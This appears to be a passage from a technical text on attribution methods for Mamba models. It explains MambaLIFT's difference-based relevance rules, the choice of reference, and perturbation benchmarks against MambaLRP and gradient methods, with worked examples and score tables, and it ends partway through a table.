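Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced this approach under the name DeepLIFT. For an input x, a reference x⁰ and a class c, the quantity to explain is

Δf_c = f_c(x) − f_c(x⁰)

Each quantity inside the network has a value a for the input and a value a⁰ for the reference, which differ by Δa = a − a⁰. The backward pass computes a multiplier for each quantity, which is the output difference it accounts for per unit of Δa. The quantity's relevance is its multiplier times Δa. Multipliers obey a chain rule like that of derivatives, but they describe finite changes.

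In a linear layer y = Wx + b, the change in the output is Δy = WΔx, so the bias cancels and absorbs no relevance. The bias can still affect the relevance map because it shifts where the unit operates on a curved activation function.

For a function of one variable, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses the ratio Δy/Δx as the multiplier, or the ordinary slope if the input equals its reference. For a SiLU with an input of −2 and a reference of 0, the ratio is −0.24/−2 = 0.12. This is the sigmoid of −2, so the rule agrees with MambaLRP's frozen sigmoid. With a reference of 2, the ratio is 0.5. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) reports more generally that the Rescale rule with a zero reference coincides with the basic LRP rule if the activation function is zero at zero.

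Finite changes also help where a gradient vanishes. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of an output that rises with the sum of two inputs until it reaches 1, then stays there. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero, so Gradient×Input assigns neither input any relevance. Setting one input to zero does not change the output either. With a reference of zero for both inputs, the Rescale rule assigns each a relevance of 0.5. The decay in Mamba saturates in a similar way, because a large step size already erases most of the previous state and increasing it further has little effect.

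### Products of two quantities

The change in a product y = ab has three parts:

Δy = b⁰Δa + a⁰Δb + ΔaΔb

The first two are the effects of changing a or b alone. The third exists only because both have changed, and nothing in the equation says which of them should receive it. Kakati and Puhan divide it equally:

R_a = (b⁰ + ½Δb) · Δa

R_b = (a⁰ + ½Δa) · Δb

If a rises from 2 to 5 and b from 1 to 3, their product rises by 13, from 2 to 15. The change in a alone contributes 3, the change in b alone contributes 4, and the product of the two changes contributes 6. That 6 is split equally, so a receives 3 + 3 = 6 and b receives 4 + 3 = 7, which sum to 13.

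The half rule and signal-take-all are special cases. If both reference values are zero, each factor receives half of the product, as under the half rule at MambaLRP's output gate. If b has the same value in both runs, a receives the whole change, as under signal-take-all. A gate therefore receives relevance if it opens only for the actual input, but none if it is equally open for the reference. The half rule and signal-take-all cannot distinguish these cases because they fix the shares in advance.

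MambaLIFT treats normalisation in the same way, as a product of the vector and a scale that depends on the vector. In the earlier example of the vector (3, 4), the frozen rule gave the 4 no relevance for the first score, although the 4 lowers that score from 1 to 0.6. With (3, 0) as the reference, the symmetric rule gives it −0.4, the full effect of its presence. (This ignores LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean.)

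### The three-factor term in the scan

With B̄_t approximated as τ_t B_t, each token adds the product τ_t B_t u_t to the state. Its change has seven parts: three from single factors, three from pairs and one from all three together. The rule gives each single-factor part to its factor, half of each pair's part to each member, and a third of the triple part to each factor. The share of the step size, without the index t, is

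R_τ = B⁰u⁰Δτ + ½u⁰ΔτΔB + ½B⁰ΔτΔu + ⅓ΔτΔBΔu

and exchanging the letters gives the shares of B and u.

Suppose that the step size τ rises from 1 to 3, the input projection B from 2 to 4 and the content u from 1 to 4. Their product rises from 2 to 48, a change of 46. The step size receives 4 + 2 + 6 + 4 = 16 of this change, the input projection 2 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 11 and the content 6 + 6 + 3 + 4 = 19. The three shares sum to 46.

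One can get the same numbers by switching the factors one at a time from their reference values to their actual values and recording how much the product rises each time.

| Order of switching | τ | B | u | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ, B, u | 4 | 6 | 36 | 46 |
| τ, u, B | 4 | 24 | 18 | 46 |
| B, τ, u | 8 | 2 | 36 | 46 |
| B, u, τ | 32 | 2 | 12 | 46 |
| u, τ, B | 16 | 24 | 6 | 46 |
| u, B, τ | 32 | 8 | 6 | 46 |
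| Average | 16 | 11 | 19 | 46 |

Every row conserves the total, but the content's share ranges from 6 to 36 depending on the order. Averaging that share over all orders gives its Shapley value, which is also the share the three-factor rule assigns.

One can also group two factors and apply the two-factor rule twice. The content then receives 21 if τ and B form the group, and 18 with either of the other groupings. This difference is the dependence on order that You and colleagues found in repeated halving. Kakati and Puhan prove that averaging over the three groupings also gives their rule.

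Integrated Gradients further justifies the formula for R_τ. If all three factors move in a straight line and at the same rate from their reference values to their actual values, Integrated Gradients gives the step size the average of (B⁰ + sΔB)(u⁰ + sΔu)Δτ over s from 0 to 1. Evaluating this average gives the same formula, including the factors ½ and ⅓.

### Why the whole map is not a Shapley attribution

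These equivalences hold for the product by itself. In the network, the block computes τ_t and B_t from u_t, so the three factors are not independent, and u_t itself depends on many pixels. Computing a pixel's Shapley value would require running the whole model with different sets of pixels at their reference values. Kakati and Puhan state that MambaLIFT's complete map is not a Shapley attribution.

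Local rules can depart far from the Shapley value of a whole function, as an example from Shrikumar and colleagues shows. A small network computes the minimum of two inputs as i_1 − max(0, i_1 − i_2). For inputs of 5 and 3 and a reference of zero, the output is 3. The linear and Rescale rules assign all of it to the smaller input. The Shapley value gives each input 1.5, because the minimum stays at zero until both are present. Shrikumar and colleagues designed a more elaborate rule, RevealCancel, for such cases, but MambaLIFT keeps the simpler Rescale rule.

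### Following relevance back through time

The state update also contains the product Ā_t h_(t−1), in which both the decay and the old state can differ between the two runs. The two-factor rule multiplies the relevance carried by the old state by the midpoint of the two decays:

Ā_t⁰ + ½ΔĀ_t

With a decay of 0.9 for the reference and 0.5 for the input, the midpoint is 0.7. If these values repeat over five steps, the multiplier for a token's content shrinks to 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent. The frozen scan uses the actual decay, so its multiplier shrinks to 0.5⁵, or 3 per cent. MambaLIFT offsets the difference with the relevance it assigns to the decays.

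The multiplier of a state h_t, written m(h_t), adds what it receives from the output at its own position to what it receives from the next state:

m(h_t) = (C_t⁰ + ½ΔC_t) · m(y_t) + (Ā_(t+1)⁰ + ½ΔĀ_(t+1)) · m(h_(t+1))

In the earlier film-review example, the word "however" kept only 5 per cent of a channel's evidence, taking it from −4 to −0.2. The frozen rule assigned all of the −0.2 to the earlier words and nothing to "however". With a reference in which the channel holds no evidence and the decay is 1, the change to explain is still −0.2. The table shows how it divides between the earlier words and "however" for three choices of the decay used to propagate relevance back.

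| Decay used for the old state | Earlier words | "However" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual, 0.05 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Midpoint, 0.52 | −2.1 | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| Reference, 1 | −4.0 | 3.8 | −0.2 |

The midpoint rule assigns "however" a positive contribution to the output, which seems right, but the amount, 1.9, comes from a convention. Using the actual decay instead reproduces the frozen result here, and using the reference decay gives "however" the full 3.8 by which it raised the score. The split also depends on the reference. If the evidence of −4 were present in both runs and only the decay differed, all three choices would give "however" 3.8 and the earlier words nothing.

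Over the whole scan, the relevance of the intermediate states cancels as it does in the frozen scan, which leaves

Σ_t R(y_t) = Σ_t [R(τ_t) + R(B_t) + R(C_t) + R(u_t)]

In the frozen scan, the right side contained only R(u_t).

### Separating and merging the routes

Kakati and Puhan record five routes through each scan: the step size, the input projection, the readout, the content that passes through the state, and the content that takes the skip path D u_t. The step size scales what a token adds to the state and also sets how much of the old state is kept. It therefore has two multipliers, which can have opposite signs, and the method adds them before propagating relevance further back.

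All five routes lead to the same u_t. The content routes reach it directly, while the relevance of τ_t, B_t and C_t passes through the projections that computed them. Once the rules have fixed each local share, the rest of the backward pass is linear, so sending each route's relevance to the block's input separately and adding the results there doesn't change the total. VMamba scans the image in four directions, so the method keeps four sets of routes and merges them at their common source.

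The residual connections add two more routes: the identity path, which carries the block's input forward unchanged, and the path through the MLP. For each block, the relevance on all routes adds up to the full Δf_c, so adding shares across blocks would count the same difference repeatedly.

Memory is the part of the relevance of τ_t, B_t and the recurrent content that reaches the output at least one step after entering the state, so it is not an additional route. A token's immediate effect through the state therefore counts as content or selection, but not as memory.

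Kakati and Puhan tested whether one route could stand in for the rest by keeping only some of the routes at a junction and computing the rank correlation between the resulting pixel relevances and those in the complete map. The correlation was 0.71 when they kept only the selection parameters at the scan's input, and between 0.44 and 0.77 when they kept a single scan direction. Across all such tests, the relevance sum ranged from 3 to 244 per cent of Δf_c. The sum can exceed 100 per cent because the missing routes can carry negative relevance.

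### Different maps with the same sum

Rules that conserve relevance can still produce different maps. Kakati and Puhan measured these differences on 1,000 ImageNet images with VMamba-T, changing one rule at a time. The distance in the table is the size of the difference between two maps, relative to the size of the standard map.

| Change to MambaLIFT | Relevance sum as a share of Δf_c | Rank correlation with standard map | Distance from standard map |
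|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grouped pairs, three versions | 1 | 0.995 to 0.997 | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Single order τ, B, u | 1 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Single order u, B, τ | 1 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| Actual decay instead of midpoint | 1 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Reference decay instead of midpoint | 1 | 0.54 | 1.26 |
| Single-factor parts only | −0.007 | 0.15 | 1.05 |

All the versions in the table except the last conserve the output difference, yet their correlations with the standard map fall as low as 0.54. With the reference decay, the difference from the standard map is larger than the standard map itself. Each of these maps would pass a conservation check, so the check cannot be the reason to prefer one.

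The grouped versions hardly differ from the direct rule, so the ambiguity in repeated halving has little practical effect here. Choosing a single order matters more, as the small example suggests. In that example, the content's share varied between 18 and 21 across groupings, but between 6 and 36 across orders. Keeping only the single-factor parts loses almost the entire sum, so the interactions between factors are too large to ignore. Any method that credits the selection parameters needs a convention for dividing these interactions.

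Dividing relevance equally between τ_t and u_t is a reasonable convention if there is no reason to favour either factor. However, the argument for signal-take-all in LSTMs was that a gate and a signal play different roles. Someone who accepts that argument for Mamba would not consider the equal division neutral.

A further test capped the number of steps relevance could stay in the state. The capped versions do not conserve relevance, because they leave out any effect that takes longer than the cap to reach the output.

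| Longest delay, in steps | Relevance sum as a share of Δf_c | Rank correlation with standard map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 64 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| 256 | 1.01 | 0.998 |

As the limit rises from 0 to 4 steps, the sum gets further from its target, but the map gets closer to the complete one. So the size of a conservation error is a poor guide to the error in the ranking. The test also shows that the state matters over dozens of steps but seldom over hundreds, although a scan in the first block covers 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions.

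### The choice of reference

Changing the reference alters the maps even more than changing the rules does. Kakati and Puhan compared the maps from a uniform reference image in ImageNet's average colour with those from seven other reference settings.

| Reference | Output difference Δf_c | Rank correlation with mean-colour map |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 8.94 | 1 |
| Black | 8.93 | 0.11 |
| White | 8.98 | 0.22 |
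| Slight blur | 5.28 | 0.11 |
| Medium blur | 7.76 | 0.19 |
| Strong blur | 8.53 | 0.30 |
| One noise image | 8.95 | 0.26 |
| Average over four noise images | 8.95 | 0.39 |

The black and mean-colour references give almost the same output difference, but the pixel rankings in their maps are almost unrelated. One reason is that relevance is a multiplier times the pixel's change from its reference, so a pixel that matches its reference receives exactly zero. With a black reference, a dog's black fur cannot receive any relevance, however important it is to the classifier. Similarly, when the reference is a blurred copy of the image, smooth areas receive little relevance because blurring barely changes them.

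Pixel-level noise may account for some of the disagreement. Kakati and Puhan made this comparison with the basic rule in the convolutions (γ = 0) to isolate the effect of the reference. Their standard configuration uses the γ-rule with γ = 0.15, which reduces noise. The correlations might be higher with that setting, but they do not report them in the preprint.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) describes a DeepLIFT reference as a typical, uninformative background value. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend choosing one by asking what differences should be measured against. For DNA sequences, they used the expected frequencies of the four letters or averaged over shuffled copies of the sequence. For handwritten digits, they used an image of zeros, which is the actual background, but photographs have no such natural background.

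Kakati and Puhan used four random noise images as references and averaged the resulting maps because this setting, combined with γ = 0.15, had the highest perturbation score on their calibration images. That criterion is practical, but it makes the reference depend on the perturbation test. In 2025, Arras and colleagues raised a related objection to Integrated Gradients, because the choice of reference can strongly affect the quality of an explanation and, in ordinary use, there is no known answer to tune it against.

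### The shares in VMamba-T

The method can also measure how much relevance each mechanism carries. In each of VMamba-T's 14 blocks, the identity path has the largest share, between 38 and 84 per cent. The scan module and the MLP account for the rest.

Within the scan module, the content has positive relevance in all 14 blocks, while the selection parameters have negative relevance in nine. This negative relevance could reflect ordinary forgetting rather than harm to the classifier, although Kakati and Puhan do not test this explanation. If the state holds positive evidence and a large step size erases part of it, the midpoint rule gives the content more relevance than the remaining evidence and gives the step size negative relevance. With the signs in the "however" example reversed, the content would receive 2.1 and selection −1.9.

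Memory accounts for 21 per cent of the scan's relevance in the first block, 59 to 76 per cent in the third of the model's four stages, and near 60 per cent in the last. In several blocks of the second and third stages, the average delay between entering the state and reaching the output is 24 to 41 steps. The second stage's grid is 28 positions wide, so a row-by-row scan takes 28 steps to get from one patch to the one directly below it. Delays of this length would let the state connect vertical neighbours.

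In this profile, the order of the blocks depends less on the choice of reference than the amounts of relevance do. Ranking the blocks by content, memory or total scan relevance gives nearly the same order under noise, mean-colour and blurred references, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.99. Rankings by selection relevance agree less, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.80, and agree least in the early blocks. But memory's share of the whole output difference on 250 images was 30 per cent with noise, 10 per cent with the mean colour and 56 per cent with blur.

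A statement such as "memory contributes 30 per cent" is therefore incomplete without the reference. It also does not predict what would happen if the memory were disabled, since the results of Kakati and Puhan's interventions agree only weakly with the shares.

### Freezing or sharing

Freezing has practical advantages. The method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues is many times faster than the current implementation of MambaLIFT, and it doesn't require choosing a reference or a rule for dividing the scan's interactions, both of which can change MambaLIFT's maps considerably.

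MambaLRP still has an implicit reference. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that Gradient×Input implicitly measures each input from zero, and MambaLRP also multiplies the input by a derivative. In a normalised image, zero is the mean colour, so a pixel of exactly that colour receives no relevance from MambaLRP either. MambaLRP also assigns interactions entirely to the content, which is a convention too.

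The methods also differ in what they explain. MambaLRP treats the selection parameters as given and attributes the score to the content. MambaLIFT explains the difference between the score and the reference score, and the parameters receive a share of the relevance because they differ between the two runs. As the copying experiment suggested, MambaLRP's explanation may be enough for an image classifier that relies little on selection, but it leaves out more when a language model must look something up.

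One could also avoid the problem by changing the network. In 2019, Arras and colleagues proposed LSTMs whose gates have no direct connection to the current input, so that the input receives relevance only through the signal. The same change would remove the selectivity of Mamba's scan, which comes from making the parameters depend on the current token.

Kakati and Puhan tested MambaLIFT only on two VMamba image classifiers with one state value per channel and no output gate, so it remains untested in the cases where its advantage should be greatest. Several state values per channel would let C_t select among them, which is closer to a lookup, instead of only scaling one value. An output gate would add another product in every block, and the split of relevance between its factors would again depend on the reference. The two-factor and three-factor rules extend to both cases without new mathematics,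 but Kakati and Puhan leave open how well the method works there and report no language experiments.

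## Perturbation tests and the ranking against gradient methods

Conservation does not determine how a map should rank the inputs, so choosing between maps requires another test. The most common is the perturbation test, or pixel flipping, in which researchers remove parts of the input in order of relevance and record how the model's output changes. The main evidence that LRP explains Mamba models better than gradient methods do comes from this test.

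### The test and its score

The researchers rank the input features, which can be pixels or tokens, by relevance. They replace the most relevant one with a placeholder, such as a grey pixel, run the model again and record its output for the explained class. They then replace the next feature as well, and continue until none of the original input remains. The recorded outputs form a curve that falls early when the ranking is good, so *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) treats a smaller area under the curve as a sign that the explanation found the features that matter.

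Removing the features in the reverse order gives another curve, which a good ranking keeps high for as long as possible. Both Rezaei Jafari and colleagues and Kakati and Puhan subtract one area from the other to get the perturbation score:

ΔA = A(least relevant first) − A(most relevant first)

With the removed fraction of the input on the horizontal axis, each area is the average output along its curve.

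The test can also start from a blank input and restore the features one at a time. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note that this insertion test gives identical results. Restoring the most relevant features first produces the same partial inputs as removing the least relevant first, in the opposite order.

For example, suppose four features contribute 5, 3, 1 and −2 to a linear model's output of 7, and replacing a feature sets its contribution to zero. A correct map ranks the features from 5 down to −2.

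| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 7 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Least relevant first | 7 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 6.375 |

Each removal covers a quarter of the horizontal axis, so the area is the sum of each step's average height, divided by four. The score is 6.375 − 0.625 = 5.75.

A map that swapped the relevances of the features contributing 5 and 1 would score 1.75. Random rankings score zero on average, because both orders are equally random. Reversing the correct ranking swaps the two curves and gives −5.75. A negative score therefore means the output depends more on the features at the bottom of the ranking than on those at the top.

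When contributions simply add, as they do here, the score has a closed form. If c_k is the contribution of the feature in place k of n, then

ΔA = Σ_k c_k · (n + 1 − 2k)/n

With four features, the weights are 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75. Mistakes at either end of the ranking therefore count more than mistakes in the middle.

The score depends only on the order of the relevances. A map with relevances of 50, 4, 3.9 and −0.1 would also score 5.75, although they add up to 57.8 instead of 7. The perturbation test cannot detect this kind of error, but a conservation check can.

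The score is also in the units of the model's output, so doubling all of a model's outputs would double every score without changing the maps. Scores can be compared between methods on the same model and task, but a higher score on a different model does not mean that model's explanations are better.

The perturbation test removes features cumulatively, so it can detect features that substitute for each other. In the earlier example, where the output saturates at 1, removing either input alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output to zero. Leave-one-out would therefore assign no importance to either input, whereas a map that ranks both at the top scores well on the perturbation test.

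### Signed and absolute rankings

The four-feature example ranks features by signed relevance, so the feature that lowers the output comes last. Kakati and Puhan instead sum each pixel's relevance over the colour channels and rank the pixels by the absolute value of that sum, so a pixel with strong evidence against the class comes near the top.

Ranking by absolute value changes the order of the contributions in the example to 5, 3, −2, 1 and lowers the score from 5.75 to 4.25, although the relevances are exactly right. This ranking shows how strongly a feature affects the output but ignores the direction, so a map with every sign reversed would get the same score.

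Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe ranking features by importance but do not say whether the ranking takes sign into account. If it does, their test disadvantages the attention-style maps, which have no negative values and so cannot mark a feature as evidence against the class. In the example, a non-negative map with perfect magnitudes would score only 4.25. This disadvantage would be fair if the purpose is to find evidence for and against a class, but not if it is only to find the parts of the input that matter.

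### Unfamiliar inputs and replacement values

A photograph with half its pixels greyed out looks unlike anything in the training data. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) warns that this mismatch can make comparisons between explanation methods misleading. The classifier's output may fall because the greyed-out pixels carried evidence for the class, or because the classifier responds unpredictably to such images.

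*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) demonstrates the problem by including random removal in a comparison of attribution methods. It explains the falling output by both the loss of information in the removed pixels and the isolation of the remaining ones. Scattered removals cover the whole image with specks, which can confuse a classifier even if none of the removed pixels was important.

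Subtracting the two areas cancels much of the damage from random specks, which a test using only one curve would include in each method's result. When Kakati and Puhan removed pixels at random from images given to VMamba-T, the average output along the curve was 5.47 in one order and 5.48 in the reverse order, a difference of only 0.01.

The cancellation may be incomplete for maps that differ in smoothness. If a map concentrates its relevance on a compact object, removing the least relevant pixels first leaves the object intact until late in the test. A noisy map with the same average relevance in each region would leave specks across the image. The smooth map could then score higher partly because of the shapes it leaves behind. This matters for Mamba because some settings that raise the scores, such as the γ-rule, also reduce noise. A fixed blob in the centre of every image would be a useful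 baseline because it is smooth and contains no information about that image, but neither benchmark reports one.

The placeholder also affects the result. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, describe replacements ranging from the mean colour to inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible content. They find that perturbation benchmarks can rank the same explanation methods in contradictory ways, and that the rankings disagree more when some studies remove the most influential features first and others the least influential. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues follow the paper's recommendation to combine both orders.

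Each replacement removes different information. Grey removes a pixel's colour and detail but introduces sharp edges, and the outline of a grey region can reveal the object. Blurring avoids most of the edges but leaves the rough layout visible. Inpainting produces more natural images, but the generative model may restore the object that the test was supposed to remove. Training the classifier on images with missing patches would make such images familiar to it, but the test would then evaluate explanations of a different model.

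*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* likewise reports that different pixel-perturbation strategies give conflicting rankings. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows how someone could exploit this, since seemingly innocent changes to an evaluation's settings greatly altered its outcome across several datasets, models and explanation methods. It recommends ranking methods over many settings instead of one.

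### The length of the curve and the choice of output

A method can lead early in the removal and fall behind later. For the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) found that the curve for Integrated Gradients fell by far the fastest at first, then stagnated. Integrated Gradients would therefore have compared better with the other methods in a test that stopped early than in one that continued to the end.

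Both Mamba studies remove the input 10 per cent at a time until none is left. Kakati and Puhan's images have 224 × 224 pixels, so each step replaces about 5,000 of them. Two maps therefore get the same score if they differ only in how they order the 5,000 most relevant pixels.

Studies also differ in the output they track. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues record the logit, the raw score of the predicted class, whereas the original evaluation of the attention-style maps recorded accuracy, which is how often the correct class still had the highest score. The logit reflects changes too small to alter the prediction, but it doesn't account for the other classes. If the scores of two classes fall from 9 and 6 to 6 and 3, the leading class's logit drops by a third, yet the prediction and the relative probability of the two classes stay the same. Accuracy would not change either. But accuracy would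 also stay the same if only the leading score fell, from 9 to 6.1, even though the lead would shrink from 3 to 0.1.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* recommends comparing methods with both a random ranking and the best ranking that a direct search can find. Both Mamba benchmarks include the first but not the second, so they can show which method scores best but not how close it comes to the highest achievable score.

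### The 2024 benchmark

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested language models with 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on four classification tasks:

- SST-2 contains film reviews with positive or negative sentiment.
- Medical BIOS contains short biographies of people in five medical occupations.
- SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.
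- Emotion contains tweets that express one of six emotions.

The models were between 89 and 95 per cent accurate. For images, the researchers used the pretrained Vim-S and set pixels to zero after normalisation, which corresponds to the mean colour. All scores are for the logit of the predicted class.

| Task and model | Random | Gradient×Input | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Attention Rollout | MambaAttr | LRP-LN | MambaLRP |
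|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 130M | −0.012 | 0.078 | 1.377 | 0.857 | 0.657 | 1.190 | 0.877 | 1.978 |
| SST-2, 1.4B | −0.106 | −0.106 | −0.383 | 0.216 | 0.431 | 0.626 | 0.961 | 1.248 |
| SST-2, 2.8B | 0.007 | −0.043 | −0.675 | 0.322 | 0.452 | 0.341 | 0.820 | 1.157 |
| Medical BIOS, 130M | 0.044 | 0.200 | 1.661 | 1.296 | 2.228 | 3.126 | 2.217 | 3.906 |
| Medical BIOS, 1.4B | −0.014 | −0.634 | −2.300 | 1.065 | 1.076 | 3.006 | 3.456 | 4.234 |
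| Medical BIOS, 2.8B | −0.037 | −1.434 | −1.908 | 1.937 | 2.241 | 5.326 | 5.305 | 7.083 |
| SNLI, 130M | 0.010 | −0.039 | 0.486 | 0.453 | 0.242 | 0.513 | 0.673 | 0.989 |
| SNLI, 1.4B | 0.002 | −0.039 | −0.687 | 0.218 | 0.371 | 0.554 | 0.656 | 0.897 |
| SNLI, 2.8B | 0.000 | 0.083 | −0.747 | 0.331 | 0.292 | 0.343 | 0.731 | 0.899 |
| Emotion, 130M | −0.001 | −0.787 | 1.808 | 1.808 | 0.389 | 2.003 | 3.079 | 3.523 |
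| Emotion, 1.4B | 0.000 | −0.409 | −1.852 | 2.010 | 1.483 | 4.706 | 5.199 | 5.397 |
| Emotion, 2.8B | 0.000 | −1.533 | −4.228 | 4.314 | 0.530 | 3.849 | 5.094 | 5.637 |
| ImageNet, Vim-S | −0.001 | −0.018 | 0.209 | 1.217 | 2.427 | 2.676 | 2.548 | 4.715 |

MambaLRP has the highest score in all 13 rows. Its lead over the next method ranges from 4 per cent on Emotion with the 1.4-billion-parameter model to 76 per cent on Vim-S. The study gives no confidence intervals, so the smallest leads could be due to chance, and the consistent result across tasks is better evidence than any one of them.

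Gradient×Input scores below the random ranking in nine rows, equals it in one and exceeds it in three. Its map of a Vim-S prediction orders the pixels by their effect no better than chance. Integrated Gradients always does better than Gradient×Input but worse than LRP-LN. Its gap to LRP-LN is small on SST-2 with the smallest model, where Integrated Gradients scores 0.857 and LRP-LN scores 0.877.

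LRP-LN comes closest to MambaLRP in nine of the 13 rows. It is essentially Gradient×Input with the normalisation scale frozen, so this repair alone produces much better rankings. On Vim-S, the repair accounts for a little over half of the improvement from Gradient×Input to MambaLRP.

In the table, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients have identical scores to three decimal places on Emotion with the smallest model, as do Random and Gradient×Input on SST-2 with the 1.4-billion-parameter model. These matches may be coincidences or copying errors, but correcting a score in either pair is unlikely to change which method ranks first.

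The Vim-S scores changed considerably between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues reported 1.878 for MambaLRP, 0.792 for the best attention-style map, 0.714 for Attention Rollout, 0.647 for LRP-LN and 0.328 for Integrated Gradients. The two smaller language models have the same scores in both versions, so only the image test seems to have changed. MambaLRP came first both times, but LRP-LN moved from below Attention Rollout to above it, and MambaLRP's lead over the best competitor shrank from 137 to 76 per cent.

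### SmoothGrad's negative scores

SmoothGrad scores well above zero on all four text tasks with the smallest model, and is the closest competitor to MambaLRP on SST-2. But on the two larger models, all eight of its scores are negative, the lowest being −4.228 on Emotion.

A random ranking scores close to zero, so noise alone does not explain SmoothGrad's low score. Its maps contain a good deal of information about which tokens matter, but they rank the tokens in almost the reverse order. Reversing its ranking on Emotion with the largest model would give a score of 4.228, nearly as high as that of Integrated Gradients. On SNLI, the reversed rankings would come second to MambaLRP for both larger models.

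Relevances with the wrong sign would explain this result if the ranking is signed. Gradient×Input can reverse the sign of relevance at the SiLU, in the scan and at normalisation layers, and the gradients that SmoothGrad averages have the same problems. Averaging removes random fluctuations but not an error that occurs in every noisy copy. Noise might therefore mask a systematic reversal in Gradient×Input and keep its score near zero, while SmoothGrad removes the noise and makes the reversal visible.

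Most of the figures fit this explanation. On the larger models, Gradient×Input is also negative in seven of eight cases, though usually by much less. The smallest model's results on Emotion do not fit, because Gradient×Input scores −0.787 and SmoothGrad 1.808.

The amount of noise could also be responsible. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the same noise level for every model, following the original SmoothGrad paper. The same noise distorts small token embeddings more than large ones, and embedding size can differ between models. With too much noise, the average would reflect how the model responds to distorted embeddings rather than to the actual sentence. Repeating the test with less noise and with an absolute ranking would help separate the two explanations. The current scores show only that this configuration of SmoothGrad fails on larger Mamba language models.

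### The 2026 benchmark

Kakati and Puhan evaluated VMamba-T and VMamba-B on 1,000 ImageNet images from 617 classes. They had chosen the settings of MambaLIFT and MambaLRP on 1,000 other images, using only VMamba-T, and kept them fixed for both models. They specified in advance that replacement with the mean colour would be the main test.

The table gives the mean score with its 95 per cent confidence interval, and the percentage of images on which the score was positive.

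| Method | VMamba-T | Positive | VMamba-B | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) | 49.9% | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.04) | 50.8% |
| Gradient×Input | 0.12 (0.01 to 0.23) | 51.1% | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.05) | 46.4% |
| Integrated Gradients, mean colour | 0.42 (0.31 to 0.53) | 58.0% | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) | 58.3% |
| LRP-LN | 0.94 (0.83 to 1.06) | 69.3% | 0.88 (0.77 to 0.99) | 68.6% |
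| SmoothGrad | 1.36 (1.26 to 1.46) | 80.1% | 1.07 (0.97 to 1.17) | 74.7% |
| Integrated Gradients, noise | 2.54 (2.44 to 2.63) | 97.2% | 2.68 (2.59 to 2.78) | 98.4% |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 (3.78 to 3.97) | 99.7% | 3.72 (3.62 to 3.81) | 99.7% |
| MambaLIFT | 4.16 (4.06 to 4.26) | 99.8% | 3.81 (3.71 to 3.91) | 99.8% |

The methods rank in the same order on both models. Gradient×Input is again close to chance, and the two methods with Mamba-specific rules do much better than the rest. Even on individual images, these two almost always order the pixels better than chance.

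Both orders of removal contribute to each score, as its two underlying areas show. When MambaLIFT ranks the pixels, VMamba-T's average output is 3.37 with the most relevant removed first and 7.53 with the least relevant removed first. Random removal gives about 5.5 either way, so MambaLIFT does about 2.1 better than random removal in each direction. SmoothGrad does only about 0.7 better in each.

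### The reference in Integrated Gradients

Using four noise images as references instead of one image in the mean colour raises the score of Integrated Gradients from 0.42 to 2.54 on VMamba-T and from 0.49 to 2.68 on VMamba-B. This moves it from below LRP-LN and SmoothGrad to above both. Kakati and Puhan also tried a strongly blurred reference on the images used for choosing settings. It scored 2.11, compared with 0.32 for the mean colour and 2.52 for noise.

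The mean colour did worse as the reference, even though it matches the replacement in the test. With that reference, a pixel of the mean colour would receive no relevance, and replacing it would not change the output. A match between the reference and the replacement therefore does not explain high scores here.

Averaging over four noise references probably reduces random variation in the map, since it uses 120 gradients instead of 30. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the single blurred reference also did far better than the mean colour. The path from the reference to the image may matter too. Integrated Gradients averages gradients over low-contrast versions of the image when it starts from the mean colour, whereas a blurred reference already has the broad shapes and colours, so only the detail changes along the path. Kakati and Puhan do not test which of these differences is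 responsible.

Given this finding, the 2024 benchmark's score of 1.217 for Integrated Gradients on Vim-S might understate what the method can achieve. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the number of steps as its only setting and do not report trying different references. If noise references raised the score as much as they did on VMamba, Integrated Gradients could overtake LRP-LN and perhaps even MambaLRP, but the size of the gain on a different architecture can't be predicted without running the test.

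### How large MambaLIFT's lead is

Under mean-colour replacement, MambaLIFT scores 0.28 (7 per cent) higher than MambaLRP on VMamba-T and 0.09 (3 per cent) higher on VMamba-B. On VMamba-B, the confidence intervals in the table overlap, but both methods explain the same images. Kakati and Puhan therefore calculated the difference for each image, which removes much of the variation between images and allows a more precise comparison.

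They also repeated the test with the same maps, using blurred pixels as the replacement. The next table gives the 95 per cent intervals for MambaLIFT's lead.

| Replacement | Model | Lead over MambaLRP | Result against MambaLRP | Lead over Integrated Gradients with noise |
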